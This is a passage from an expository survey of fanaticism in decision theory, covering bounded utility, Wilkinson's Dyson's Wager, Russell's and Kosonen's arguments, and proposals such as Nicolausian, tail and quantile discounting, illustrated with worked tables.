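Tarsney also proves that no sensible ranking can avoid long shots of this kind entirely. The table gives a small version of the proof, with four equally likely cases and payoffs in years of happy life.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After one trade | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After two | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| After three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
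| After four | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each trade adds a year in three cases and takes away four years in the fourth. With a million cases instead of four, each trade would give an almost certain gain of one year and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million years. An agent who always put the likely gain ahead of the small risk would accept every trade and certainly end up a year worse off. The agent would prefer each gamble to the one before it, but also the first to the last. To avoid this cycle, an agent must sometimes decline a likely gain because of an unlikely loss. Bounded expected utility avoids such cycles, so it must sometimes reject likely gains for the same reason.

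### Worse for some and better for no one

Bounded utility has different drawbacks when utility measures the good of a whole population. According to total utilitarianism, one population is better than another if it contains more well-being in total. A total utilitarian who accepts bounded utility needs a social utility that rises with total well-being but levels off. Kosonen proves that combining the two views sometimes favours an option that is worse for some people and better for no one.

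Suppose social utility is 1,000W / (W + 1,000), where W is total well-being. Whatever anyone chooses, a fair coin determines the combined well-being of a large group of people, which is 9,000 on heads and zero on tails. The only choice concerns Alice, who can have a well-being of 100 either way or take a gamble that gives her 200 on heads and 50 on tails.

| Option | Total well-being on heads | Total well-being on tails | Expected social utility |
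|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays safe | 9,100 | 100 | 495.9 |
| Alice gambles | 9,200 | 50 | 474.8 |

If Alice were the only person, the gamble would have the higher expected utility, 107.1 against 90.9. It is therefore better for Alice even by a cautious standard, and it affects no one else. Yet the theory implies that playing safe is better. On heads, total well-being is already so high that Alice's extra 100 raises social utility by less than one unit, while on tails the loss of 50 lowers it by 43.

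The problem doesn't depend on Alice's attitude to risk. Kosonen's general argument uses an even chance of gaining or losing a fixed amount of well-being. Suppose this gamble were at least as good for society as playing safe, no matter how well off other people were. Then each further increase in well-being would add at least as much social utility as the last, so social utility could have no ceiling. If playing safe were always at least as good, social utility could have no floor. If social utility has both a ceiling and a floor, the better option for society must depend on how well off other people are. But other people's well-being doesn't affect which option is better for Alice, so in some cases the two rankings conflict.

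This result is awkward for utilitarians, who often defend their view with the principle that whatever is better for some and worse for no one is better overall. John Harsanyi used a version of it to show that social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Such a sum can grow without limit as the population grows. Judging populations by average well-being would avoid the conflict if each person's utility is bounded, but it can favour adding miserable people over adding happy ones. Kosonen doesn't treat the result as a reason to ignore small probabilities, because that policy violates the same principle.

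### The defence of a ceiling

Many goods have diminishing value. A thousand friends are not a hundred times as good as ten, and some philosophers think that extra years of life eventually lose their value too. The case for diminishing value is weaker for saving lives, since the last person rescued has as much to lose as the first. If the value of even one good grows without limit, the whole utility function is unbounded.

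Stopping at a trillion years is also the intuitive choice. It seems foolish to give up a near-certain trillion happy years for a 1 in 5.3 × 10^21 chance of a longer happy life, however much longer it is. Robert Aumann, whom Tarsney quotes, found it "about as hard to swallow as the idea of infinite utility" that someone would swap a long, happy and useful life for a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of something better and death otherwise.

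Beckstead and Thomas suggest that such intuitions may be unreliable, because people can't grasp enormous payoffs and would suspect a trick in real life. But the intuition that makes the devil's later trades attractive may be unreliable too, since someone who can't picture a trillion years can't easily judge how much better ten trillion would be.

Decision theory also offers some support for a ceiling on utility. The standard Continuity axiom says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is worse than B when the chance of A is small enough. If A is a St Petersburg ticket with infinite expected utility, no chance is small enough. Kosonen concludes that the standard axioms require bounded utility, at least if they apply to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. A ceiling also avoids the conflict with sure-thing reasoning that cost Lin $50.

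The alternative for anyone who keeps transitivity is recklessness, which extends to infinite payoffs. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than a hundred years for certain, the same chance of an infinite life must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They can create a splendid but finite utopia or research ways of achieving infinite value. Reckless descendants would probably devote nearly all their resources to the research until they were certain it was hopeless.

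Someone who is almost certain that value has a ceiling can still end up reckless if they give a little credence to a reckless theory. Suppose they use expected utility to handle this uncertainty, and prefer one option to another whenever every theory they take seriously ranks it at least as high and one ranks it higher. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that their own utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. Adding any positive multiple of an unbounded function to a bounded one normally gives an unbounded function, so this person is reckless too. They can avoid this by following only the theory they find most credible, but a small change in their confidence could then reverse their choices.

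Tarsney recommends incomplete preferences to people who dislike fanaticism. An agent with such preferences may have no preference between the devil's current ticket and the next, without thinking the two are equally good. The agent can then stop at a trillion years without claiming that longer lives are hardly any better. This still counts as timidity by Beckstead and Thomas's definition, since the current ticket is not worse than the next. To avoid a sure loss in a series like the one with four cases, the agent treats each choice as settling a preference that later choices must respect. However, the agent's preferences don't determine which of the devil's trades to refuse.

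## A choice between saving one life and a remote chance of endless life

Someone who accepts all of the devil's trades can say that nothing has gone wrong, and that the last ticket really is the best one. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues for this position without assuming that expected value should guide choice. It opens with Dyson's Wager, in which a donor with $2,000 must choose between two charities. One distributes bednets against malaria and would certainly prevent one death. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium could run the minds of people living blissful lives for ever. There is a tiny probability that the donation would make the difference to whether the research succeeds, and that infinitely many blissful lives would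 follow.

The case is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested positronium as a medium for computation in 1981. Wilkinson supposes that the research might have a 1 in 10^100 chance of success, where 10^100 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A donor who funds it will almost certainly have let somebody die for nothing. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research is still the better choice, and would be even if the $2,000 could save a billion people from malaria.

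Wilkinson shares the intuition against choosing the remote chance but doesn't trust it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study the paper cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These are clear mistakes, but they involve chances as large as 1%, and it doesn't follow that ignoring a chance of 1 in 10^100 is also a mistake.

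### From small trade-offs to fanaticism

Wilkinson's first argument takes the same route as the devil's trades, with lives in place of years.

1. There is some small proportional cut in probability that a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for. This principle, Minimal Tradeoffs, denies timidity, so it rules out a ceiling on utility and any cut-off below which probabilities count for nothing.
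2. If each cut is one part in a million, about 230 million of them bring the probability below 1 in 10^100. Transitivity, which rules out approving of every step but not of the whole series, then makes the last gamble better than saving one life for certain.
3. Infinitely many blissful lives are better than any finite number, so the same chance of them is better still. This step uses Stochastic Dominance, which says that a gamble is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. It rules out preferring a gamble whose prizes are worse and no more likely.

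Wilkinson concedes that a critic could reject Minimal Tradeoffs, which may seem less strange than accepting fanaticism. The next argument replaces it with Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply the value of every outcome in both by the same positive number.

1. If fanaticism is false, there is some sure gain and some small probability such that no prize with that probability is better than the sure gain.
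2. Perhaps a large enough prize with that probability is better than some smaller sure gain. If so, scaling up both options until the smaller gain matches the original one changes the verdict, which violates Scale Independence.
3. Otherwise, no prize with that probability is better than any sure gain, however trivial. Then, somewhere between that probability and certainty, there are two probabilities as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial gain at the higher one.

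Bounded utility violates Scale Independence. Under the earlier function U(n) = 1,000n / (n + 1,000), a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving two million lives is slightly better than saving one life for certain (an expected utility of 0.9995 against 0.9990). Doubling the number of lives in both options reverses the ranking, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving four million lives is much worse than saving two for certain (0.9998 against 1.996).

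Wilkinson finds this absurd, because each extra life adds the same value however many there already are. Someone with bounded utility could agree about the value and still be more cautious when more is at stake. Wilkinson replies that total value has no natural unit, so a rule that responds to scale needs information that the theory of value doesn't provide. A theory that counts lives could supply a unit, but Wilkinson sees no independent reason to add one.

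### Why a donor might need to study ancient history

Other arguments in the paper concern events the donor can't affect. Suppose social utility is again 1,000W / (W + 1,000), where W is now the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. One option adds 10 units of welfare for certain, and the other has a 1 in 200 chance of adding a million. The table gives each option's expected utility for two possible amounts of welfare in ancient Egypt, ignoring everyone else.

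| Welfare in ancient Egypt | 10 units for certain | 1 in 200 chance of a million | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.90 | 5.00 | The sure gain |
| 9,000 | 900.10 | 900.50 | The gamble |

If the Egyptians' welfare was 9,000, utility is at 900 out of a possible 1,000. Ten more units of welfare add only 0.10, while the gamble offers a 1 in 200 chance of nearly all the remaining 100. The gamble becomes the better choice once the background welfare passes about 994. A donor who gave each figure in the table a probability of one half would choose the sure gain, but would have to switch to the gamble if an Egyptologist established that the higher figure was correct.

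Philosophers first raised this "Egyptology" objection against judging populations by their average well-being. The donor can avoid it by accepting Background Independence, which says that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome of two gambles never changes their ranking. Wilkinson's Indology argument is aimed at people who accept this principle but reject fanaticism. It concerns the Indus Valley civilization (3300 to 1300 BCE), which is less well known to archaeologists than Egypt.

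Suppose a critic of fanaticism holds that no prize is large enough to make a one-in-a-thousand chance of it better than a sure gain of 1 unit. By Background Independence, the critic must say the same whatever the welfare of the Indus Valley was. But the critic doesn't know what it was, and this uncertainty can change the ranking.

A sure gain of 1 lifts total welfare past a given level only if the background leaves it less than 1 unit short. A gamble with a large enough prize has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of lifting the total past that level, even if the background leaves it far short. Wilkinson models the critic's uncertainty with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails. If the curve is wide enough, the background has only about a 1 in 3,100 chance of falling less than 1 unit short of the middle, but a 1 in 2 chance of falling short at all. The sure gain therefore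 raises the chance of reaching the middle by about 1 in 3,100, and the gamble by about 1 in 2,000. The gamble also does better at every other level, so it is the better option by Stochastic Dominance.

The critic must therefore prefer the gamble, while knowing that enough research on the Indus Valley would show that it isn't better, whatever the findings were. The critic could act on that conclusion only after doing the research. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

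Such uncertainty may be common in practice. Tarsney, whom Wilkinson cites, argues that we know so little about the number of inhabited planets that Stochastic Dominance alone favours many long shots with chances as low as one in a billion, and probably lower. If so, rejecting fanaticism would change fewer decisions than its critics hope.

### The same principles against fanaticism

Russell reconstructs a related argument by Beckstead and Thomas about a distant galaxy. A 99% chance of creating a trillion happy lives is clearly better than a 1% chance of creating a thousand. Suppose the thousand lives would be created only in the 1% of cases where the trillion would not. Suppose also that a thousand happy people already live in a distant galaxy, but only in the other 99% of cases. If we count everybody, we are choosing between a 99% chance of a trillion plus a thousand lives and a certainty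 of a thousand. If the distant people make no difference to which option is better, the 99% chance must still be better. Similar reasoning supports each trade in a series like the devil's, and so leads to fanaticism.

The argument relies on Separability, the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes their ranking, even if the background is uncertain. Russell shows that Separability contradicts Stochastic Dominance if only the number of happy lives matters. The proof adapts a 2009 result by Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues. Let W be a St Petersburg game whose prizes are 2, 4, 8, … happy lives. Games X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each prize is one life smaller, giving 1, 3, 7, … lives. W is better than either X or Y. By Separability, W here and an identical W in a distant galaxy must together be better than X here and Y there.

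However, we can use the coin tosses for W, plus one extra toss, to run both X and Y.

| Extra coin | Lives from X | Lives from Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | Twice W's prize, minus 1 | Twice W's prize |
| Tails | Twice W's prize, minus 1 | 1 | Twice W's prize |

X and Y each still have a ½ chance of creating 1 life, a ¼ chance of creating 3, and so on. But together they always create as many lives as the two copies of W. Separability therefore implies that the two copies of W are better than X and Y together, even though X and Y are certain to be just as good.

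A defender of fanaticism could limit Separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The limited principle is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and is enough for Beckstead and Thomas's argument. But the reason for it, that faraway lives we can't affect are irrelevant, supports the unlimited principle equally well, and that principle leads to a contradiction. One could instead keep full Separability and cap the utility of each galaxy separately, so that gains in one can't always make up for losses in another. This avoids the contradiction but also eliminates fanaticism.

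The Indology argument has a similar problem. It assumes what Russell calls Negative Reflection: if one option would not be better than another once we learned the answer to some question, whatever the answer, then it isn't better now. Fanatics violate this principle, for much the same reason that Lin refused to swap tickets. If the game across town had slightly larger prizes than Lin's, it would be the better game by Stochastic Dominance, but it would stop being better as soon as Lin learned its result, whatever the result. Russell concludes that Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that fanaticism is false, so the premises of the Indology argument can't all be true.

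The restricted version of the principle, the Sure Thing Principle, covers only questions with finitely many answers and is compatible with fanaticism. Together with Background Independence and some weaker assumptions, it implies fanaticism about gains or about losses. Russell illustrates this with a bounded function that gives n happy lives a utility of −2^−n. Zero lives have a utility of −1, one has −0.5, two have −0.25, and the total never rises above zero. Adding lives in ancient Egypt multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same positive fraction, so the ranking stays the same and the donor doesn't need to know how many people lived there. But if we extend the function to miserable lives by counting them as negative, ten of them have a utility of −1,024 and twenty have about −1 million. Utility then has no lower bound, so for any sure loss, a tiny chance of enough misery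 is worse.

Russell finds neither argument for fanaticism persuasive and doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. These results weaken the Indology argument most, because someone can't use Negative Reflection to defend a view that violates it. They don't affect Wilkinson's arguments from trade-offs and scale, so bounded utility still has the problems it had before.

### Allowing the donor to choose either charity

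Tarsney treats fanaticism as a claim about what rationality requires, and contrasts it with anti-fanaticism, the view that people must sometimes prefer the sure good to the remote chance, however large the prize. Permissivism denies both requirements.

The argument against anti-fanaticism generalizes the earlier series of trades that left an agent certainly a year worse off. Tarsney applies anti-fanaticism to small changes in probability as well as to small probabilities. In this form, it says that there is some improvement and some small probability such that people should always prefer the sure improvement to moving that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This contradicts three modest assumptions:

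- Preferences never run in a circle.
- A better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain.
- Every outcome could be better.

An anti-fanatic could accept circular preferences. Someone who ignored only differences in probability below 10^-15 would need at least 10^15 steps to complete a circle, so they would be hard to exploit. Tarsney still thinks that avoiding fanaticism doesn't justify accepting circular preferences. An anti-fanatic could instead say that all outcomes above some level have exactly the same utility, for example all those at least as good as a trillion long, happy lives. But then they wouldn't prefer to save one more person on top of the trillion, even if doing so required no sacrifice.

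There is no equally strong argument for fanaticism. Reversing the proof requires transitivity and the stronger assumption that people can rank every pair of gambles, which Tarsney is inclined to reject. Even with these assumptions, the reversed proof shows only that people must sometimes prefer a small shift in probability to a sure improvement, which agents with bounded utility already do.

Tarsney recommends incomplete preferences to people who dislike fanaticism. These preferences are a form of permissivism, since they would let the donor in Dyson's Wager reasonably choose either charity. This will disappoint anyone who thinks it is a mistake to let someone die for a 1 in 10^100 chance. Russell calls an earlier theory of Tarsney's "half-hearted" in its rejection of fanaticism for the same reason.

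Incomplete preferences also conflict with Negative Reflection. Suppose someone can't rank a wilderness hike against a one-person show, and still can't when a free sticker is added to either. One option gives the hike and a sticker on heads and the show on tails. The other gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. The option with the sticker is better by Stochastic Dominance, but however the coin lands, its outcome isn't better than the other option's. Russell notes that a similar argument applies to gambles that people can't rank. A permissivist who accepts Stochastic Dominance must therefore reject Negative Reflection, the principle behind the Indology argument, even in cases with only two possible outcomes.

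### Averaging over attitudes to risk

The donor may not be sure which of these views is right. One response is to treat this like any other uncertainty and average over the views, weighting each by its probability. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that uncertain people should then mostly behave like fanatics. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that value does or doesn't have an upper limit, and considers three offers:

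- A: 50,000 units of value if value has a limit.
- B: 10 billion units if it doesn't.
- C: a 1 in 10^100 chance of infinite value if it doesn't.

B seems better than A because it offers far more value with the same probability. If value has no limit, C is better than B for someone who maximizes expected value. If value has a limit, neither B nor C provides any value. By transitivity, C is better than A. Bentham's Bulldog extends the argument to views that ignore small probabilities, and to people who think fanaticism has only a one in 10 billion chance of being true. To avoid the conclusion, one must reject transitivity or prefer A to B.

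A reader, Michael O'Connor, objected that different theories needn't measure value on a common scale. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the argument works as long as some outcomes under one theory are clearly better than some under another. But even this assumes that we can compare the stakes across theories, and that higher stakes can make up for a lower probability. Someone who acts on the theory they find most probable would prefer A to B if they thought a limit even slightly more likely than not.

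Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, agrees that averaging lets high-stakes theories determine the choice, but considers this an objection to averaging. An act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a theory. In Baker's example, a moderate theory gives one act a score of 10 and another a score of 5, while a fanatical theory gives them 5 and 1,000,000. If the moderate theory has a probability of 0.99999 and the fanatical theory has the remaining 0.00001, the first act averages about 10 and the second about 15, so the fanatical theory determines the choice despite being very unlikely to be true.

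A ceiling on the scores would reverse this result. Baker applies a function to them that never exceeds 100, and the averages become about 10 and 5. But the same function treats stakes of 100,000 and 10,000 as practically equal, so a 51% chance of the smaller stakes outweighs a 49% chance of the larger. If the person is also unsure whether to use a ceiling, averaging over both options brings the problem back, because the stakes without a ceiling can be infinitely larger.

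Another repair rescales the theories so that equally probable ones have equal influence. Baker objects that this makes the actual stakes irrelevant. Someone equally confident in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in "Dudeism", an outlook that advises people to take it easy, would have to give them equal weight.

Even without these repairs, averaging doesn't guarantee that the view favouring the positronium research will prevail. Bentham's Bulldog couldn't find a similar argument that would let deontology, the ethics of duties and prohibitions, dominate. But Baker notes that murder may be infinitely bad under a theory that bans it absolutely. If an act has infinite value under one theory and infinite disvalue under another, the average is undefined. Any theory also has variants with the same verdict on every act but stakes a thousand or a trillion times higher, and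 it's hard to see what evidence could rule them all out.

Besides following the most probable theory, people could avoid the takeover by replacing averaging with an imagined parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain over what to do. Baker also considers the view that people should follow the correct decision theory, whether or not they know which one it is. On that view, if the correct theory isn't fanatical, the donor should buy the bednets even while suspecting that fanaticism might be true.

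## A proposal to ignore very small probabilities

A donor who buys the bednets in Dyson's Wager may want a general rule that supports the choice. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested one in February 1714, five months after sending Montmort the game that became the St Petersburg game. In his letter, which Richard Pulskamp translated in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), he advised that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they might pay. He thought this applied to ordinary lotteries too, so that a ticket is worth less than its share of the prize money if there are only one or two big prizes.

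In 1728 Bernoulli tried ignoring very small probabilities in Cramer's version of the coin game, which has prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8, … coins. He thought no sensible person would pay 20 coins to play, because sensible people treat winning more than 20 as impossible. The chance of winning 32 coins or more is 1/32, so he ignored every prize with a probability of 1/32 or less. That left the prizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 coins, which each add half a coin to the expected value, so the game was worth 2 coins. Four years later he also counted the 16-coin prize, which has a probability of exactly 1/32, and got 2½.

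Bernoulli had inferred the cut-off from what people would pay, so it couldn't also explain why they wouldn't pay more. He admitted that the boundary was imprecise, since there is hardly more reason to treat a chance of 1/100 as zero than a chance of 1/99. Cramer replied that he could ask himself how much wealth would satisfy him, but could never decide where a probability starts to count as zero.

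The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon tried to determine from mortality tables which probabilities are small enough to ignore. In a 1777 essay, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, he calculated that a 56-year-old man has one chance in 10,190 of dying within a day. Healthy men of that age don't worry about this, so Buffon concluded that nobody should care about any chance below 1 in 10,000. Daniel Bernoulli had told him in a letter that 1 in 100,000 would be better, because the tables include people who are already ill and do worry.

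Later thresholds were lower. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a blog post on this history, reports that Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for reasons like Buffon's, and that the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. The table applies each threshold to the St Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8, … ducats. Each prize that is likely enough to count adds 1 ducat to the game's expected value.

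| Threshold | Last toss that counts | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 13th | 13 ducats |
| 1 in 100,000 (Daniel Bernoulli) | 16th | 16 ducats |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 17th | 17 ducats |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 50th | 50 ducats |

Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times Monton's, but replacing it with Monton's raises the game's value only from 13 ducats to 50, because the prizes grow exactly as fast as their probabilities shrink. The choice of threshold can matter more in other games. If a single huge prize has a one-in-a-million chance, for example, Buffon's threshold makes it worthless, while Monton's gives it full weight.

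### Ignoring a chance without disbelieving it

Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) revived Bernoulli's advice and named it Nicolausian discounting. Monton argues that people should round very small probabilities down to zero before calculating expected utility, whatever the utilities are, and that they may choose their own threshold, within reason. Nicholas Smith had defended a weaker version in 2014, on which people may ignore very improbable outcomes but don't have to.

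The agent still believes that the improbable event might happen but doesn't act on the possibility, and so can respond to new evidence. Suppose someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000 meets the stranger whose odds of having supernatural powers start at one to a million. The person ignores the possibility at first, but when the stranger names a card correctly, the odds rise to about one to 19,000 and the person must take the powers into account. If the prior had been zero, the correct guess could not have raised it.

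Suppose a donor can either save 5,000 lives for certain or fund a research project. The project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a modest success that saves a million lives, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a spectacular one that saves a trillion. The modest success contributes 1,000 expected lives and the spectacular one contributes 10 million, so a donor who maximizes expected lives funds the research. A donor who follows Buffon ignores the spectacular success because its probability is below his threshold, values the research at 1,000 lives, and saves the 5,000. Replacing the trillion with any larger number would not change this donor's choice, even if the chances come from a fair lottery.

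Monton would change the rule because people who maximize expected utility will sometimes, with high probability, end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Kosonen makes a related point about the most familiar argument for maximizing, that it pays off in the long run because the average result of many gambles is very likely to be close to the expected one. In Kosonen's story, Satan offers humanity a toss of a biased coin every fifty years. Heads creates a thousand googolplex happy planets, and tails brings everyone fifty years of agony. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) Over all 20 million offers, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. The expected gain is a thousand happy planets, but accepting every offer almost guarantees a billion years of agony. Refusing is the policy most likely to turn out best, so the long-run argument here favours ignoring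 the small chance. This removes one reason to maximize expected utility in such cases, but it doesn't establish how small a probability must be before it can be ignored.

### Splitting, adding up and crossing the line

Suppose the donor's alternative would save 500 lives instead of 5,000. The research is still worth 1,000 lives under Buffon's threshold, so the donor should fund it. But the modest success could come from any of 20 equally promising compounds. If the donor lists these as 20 outcomes, each has a 1 in 20,000 chance and falls below the threshold. The research is then worth nothing, and the donor should save the 500, even though only the description has changed.

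Any outcome can be described in finer detail. In a lottery with a million tickets, each possible winning number has a one-in-a-million chance, so a donor who ignores chances that small and describes the draw by its winning number would have to ignore every possible result. Pietro Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) starts from lotteries like this, in which every outcome is improbable and none seems negligible. Someone who discounts small probabilities needs a way to tell these lotteries from the troublesome long shots. According to Tarsney, Cibinel shows that discounting can avoid fanaticism only by accepting circular preferences.

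Small chances also add up. Buffon thought that a man who secures a loved one's future without a day's delay acts from affection rather than fear of sudden death. But someone who ignores a 1 in 10,190 daily risk of death, and so keeps putting off making a will, has a 30% chance of dying without one within ten years. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or take steps to prevent them.

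The discounter can reply that the man should assess his habit as a whole, since nobody would ignore a 30% risk. But if we must judge the will over a decade, it is hard to see why we shouldn't judge Buffon's own lottery example the same way. Buffon ridiculed a man who buys a ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and 10,000 blanks, on the grounds that each day's hope is zero. Over ten years, that man has a 31% chance of winning.

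A sharp cut-off is also very sensitive to tiny changes in probability. At Buffon's threshold, a 1 in 9,999 chance of saving a billion people is worth about 100,000 lives, while a 1 in 10,001 chance is worth none. This is timidity about a very small drop in probability. Below the threshold, the rule isn't sensitive enough. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that people who exclude improbable states are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a far worse one. They also won't bet on an excluded state at any odds, so they would refuse to pay a cent for a 1 in 20,000 chance of a million dollars.

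Using ordinary expected utility to break ties would remove the indifference. If two options are equal after the agent ignores the small chances, it takes the one with the smaller risk or the milder disaster. But the agent still refuses the ticket that costs a cent, because buying it and refusing it aren't tied.

### Outcomes, states and tails

It therefore matters what exactly has the small probability, and Kosonen compares several versions. Naive discounting ignores improbable outcomes and has the splitting problem in its simplest form. State discounting ignores improbable states of the world, such as a particular ticket winning the lottery. We could avoid ignoring every state by ignoring only the least probable ones, up to some total probability, but Tarsney notes that the answer would still depend on how finely we divide the states.

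Tail discounting does better. It ranks a gamble's possible results from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end. The donor no longer needs to consider which compound succeeds, since each would save a million people. Even if the 20 compounds saved slightly different numbers of people, the donor would ignore only the trillion and the best of the 20, and the research would still be worth about 950 lives.

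Barrett (2024) explains in *In Defence of Moderation* that tail discounting has trouble when a vast outcome is already too likely to ignore. Suppose a donor can fund either a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives or speculative research with a 10^-18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. Tail discounting favours the charity. But if there is also a separate 1% chance that 10^27 happy lives will exist whatever the donor does, that outcome is too probable to ignore. The research raises its probability by 10^-18, which is worth a billion expected lives, so tail discounting now favours the research, even though the research is no more likely to achieve anything. In such cases, tail discounting is just as fanatical as maximizing expected value. Tarsney makes the same point about spending money to reduce a 50% risk of human extinction very slightly.

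Kosonen accepts that such conclusions often still follow under discounting. A *Summary* of Kosonen's work on the far future lists three arguments that discounting undermines longtermism, the view that we should prioritize the long-run future. The arguments are that extinction is too improbable to worry about, that the probable future is too small to matter much, and that no individual has a large enough chance of making a difference. Kosonen rejects all three.

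The last of these arguments relies on a different kind of discounting, which Barrett calls difference-making discounting. The agent compares each option with what would happen anyway, and ignores tiny chances of making a very large difference. This favours the charity in both of Barrett's cases. But suppose 100,000 donors each have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and at most one of them would succeed. Under Buffon's threshold, each donor should ignore that chance, although together they have a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe. Kosonen considers counting the difference people make together, but this also has problems.

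### Paying twice for a free box

Whichever version agents adopt, they may pay for things they could have had free. Philosophers call a series of trades that exploits someone this way a money pump. The table adapts one of Barrett's examples to Buffon's threshold. Both boxes win with probability 1 in 8,000, and otherwise both lose. For simplicity, the agent values each dollar equally.

| | Winners (1 in 16,000) | Winners (1 in 16,000) | Losers (7,999 in 8,000) |
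|---|---|---|---|
| Risky box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe box | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10 |

The agent ignores both of the Risky box's unlikely results, because each has a probability below 1 in 10,000, and values the box at $20. It counts the Safe box's $100,000, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000, and values that box at $22.50. The agent will therefore pay a dollar for the Safe box even if it could have the Risky box for free.

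The agent then learns whether the boxes are winners. If they are losers, the Risky box contains $10 more than the other box. If they are winners, the Risky box offers an even chance of a million dollars, which has an expected value of $500,000, compared with $100,000 for the other box. Either way, the agent pays to swap for the Risky box, which it could have taken for free at the start. Here the agent has only two possible results to learn, whereas Lin's $50 loss required infinitely many.

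An agent who foresees the swap can take the Risky box at once. But if the choice is between paying for the Safe box now and picking either box free after the announcement, foresight doesn't help. The agent knows it would pick the Risky box later, and it currently values that box less, so it pays for a Safe box that would soon have been free. Another reply is resolute choice, in which the agent plans to take the Safe box free after the announcement and sticks to that plan even though the Risky box then looks better. Kosonen examines resolute choice and other ways out, and still considers this money pump a difficult challenge for discounting.

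Barrett replies that fanatics do worse. Someone with Lin's preferences will pay a little to exchange a St Petersburg ticket for a slightly better one. After learning what the better one has won, they will pay any finite sum to get the first one back. The discounter loses only a limited amount. This is a good answer to a fanatic, but it doesn't help against someone with bounded utility, who can avoid both money pumps, as Barrett acknowledges. On this point, changing the utility function works better than changing the rule.

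### Other ways to change the rule

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney proposes a rule that needs no threshold. He aims to make long shots optional, so that nobody has to give up a large and likely good for a 10^-30 chance of an astronomical one. Under his rule, an option is permissible unless another is better by Stochastic Dominance, the principle that Wilkinson also relied on. A sure gain is more likely to achieve something, while a long shot is more likely to achieve a great deal, so neither dominates and the agent may choose either.

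Taken alone, this rule permits too much, since it would let someone save one life for certain rather than take a 99% chance of saving a million. Barrett uses a small example to show that uncertainty about the rest of the world makes the rule stricter. The example has five equally likely cases, which differ in how many lives exist elsewhere.

| Lives in each case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
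| Elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total if the agent adds one life for certain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total if the agent takes a 1 in 5 chance of adding 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The sure gain gives an equal chance of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 lives in total. The gamble gives an equal chance of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000, so it dominates and the agent has to take it. In this example, the number of lives elsewhere depends on whether the gamble would pay off, but Tarsney's argument about inhabited planets doesn't need such a link. If he is right that Stochastic Dominance alone favours many one-in-a-billion chances, then under the rule people can decline only the most extreme long shots.

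Tarsney also describes two ways to reject long shots more consistently, without endorsing either. One, which he calls compact expected utility (Compact EU), is the earlier idea that all outcomes at least as good as a trillion long, happy lives might have the same utility. It changes the utilities but keeps the rule. An improvement that raises every outcome to that level is then at least as good as any gamble.

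Quantile discounting does change the rule. The agent lines up each option's results from worst to best and compares the two options at every point, worst with worst, median with median and so on. If one option is better along nearly the whole line, the agent ignores the very short stretch where the other is better, however large the difference there. In Barrett's case with the 1% chance of a vast future, the charity is better everywhere except along a stretch of length 10^-18, so the agent chooses it. But this rule allows circular preferences. An agent who ignores stretches of up to a quarter would accept every trade in Tarsney's earlier series of four and end up a year worse off for certain. With Buffon's threshold, such a circle takes at least 10,000 trades.

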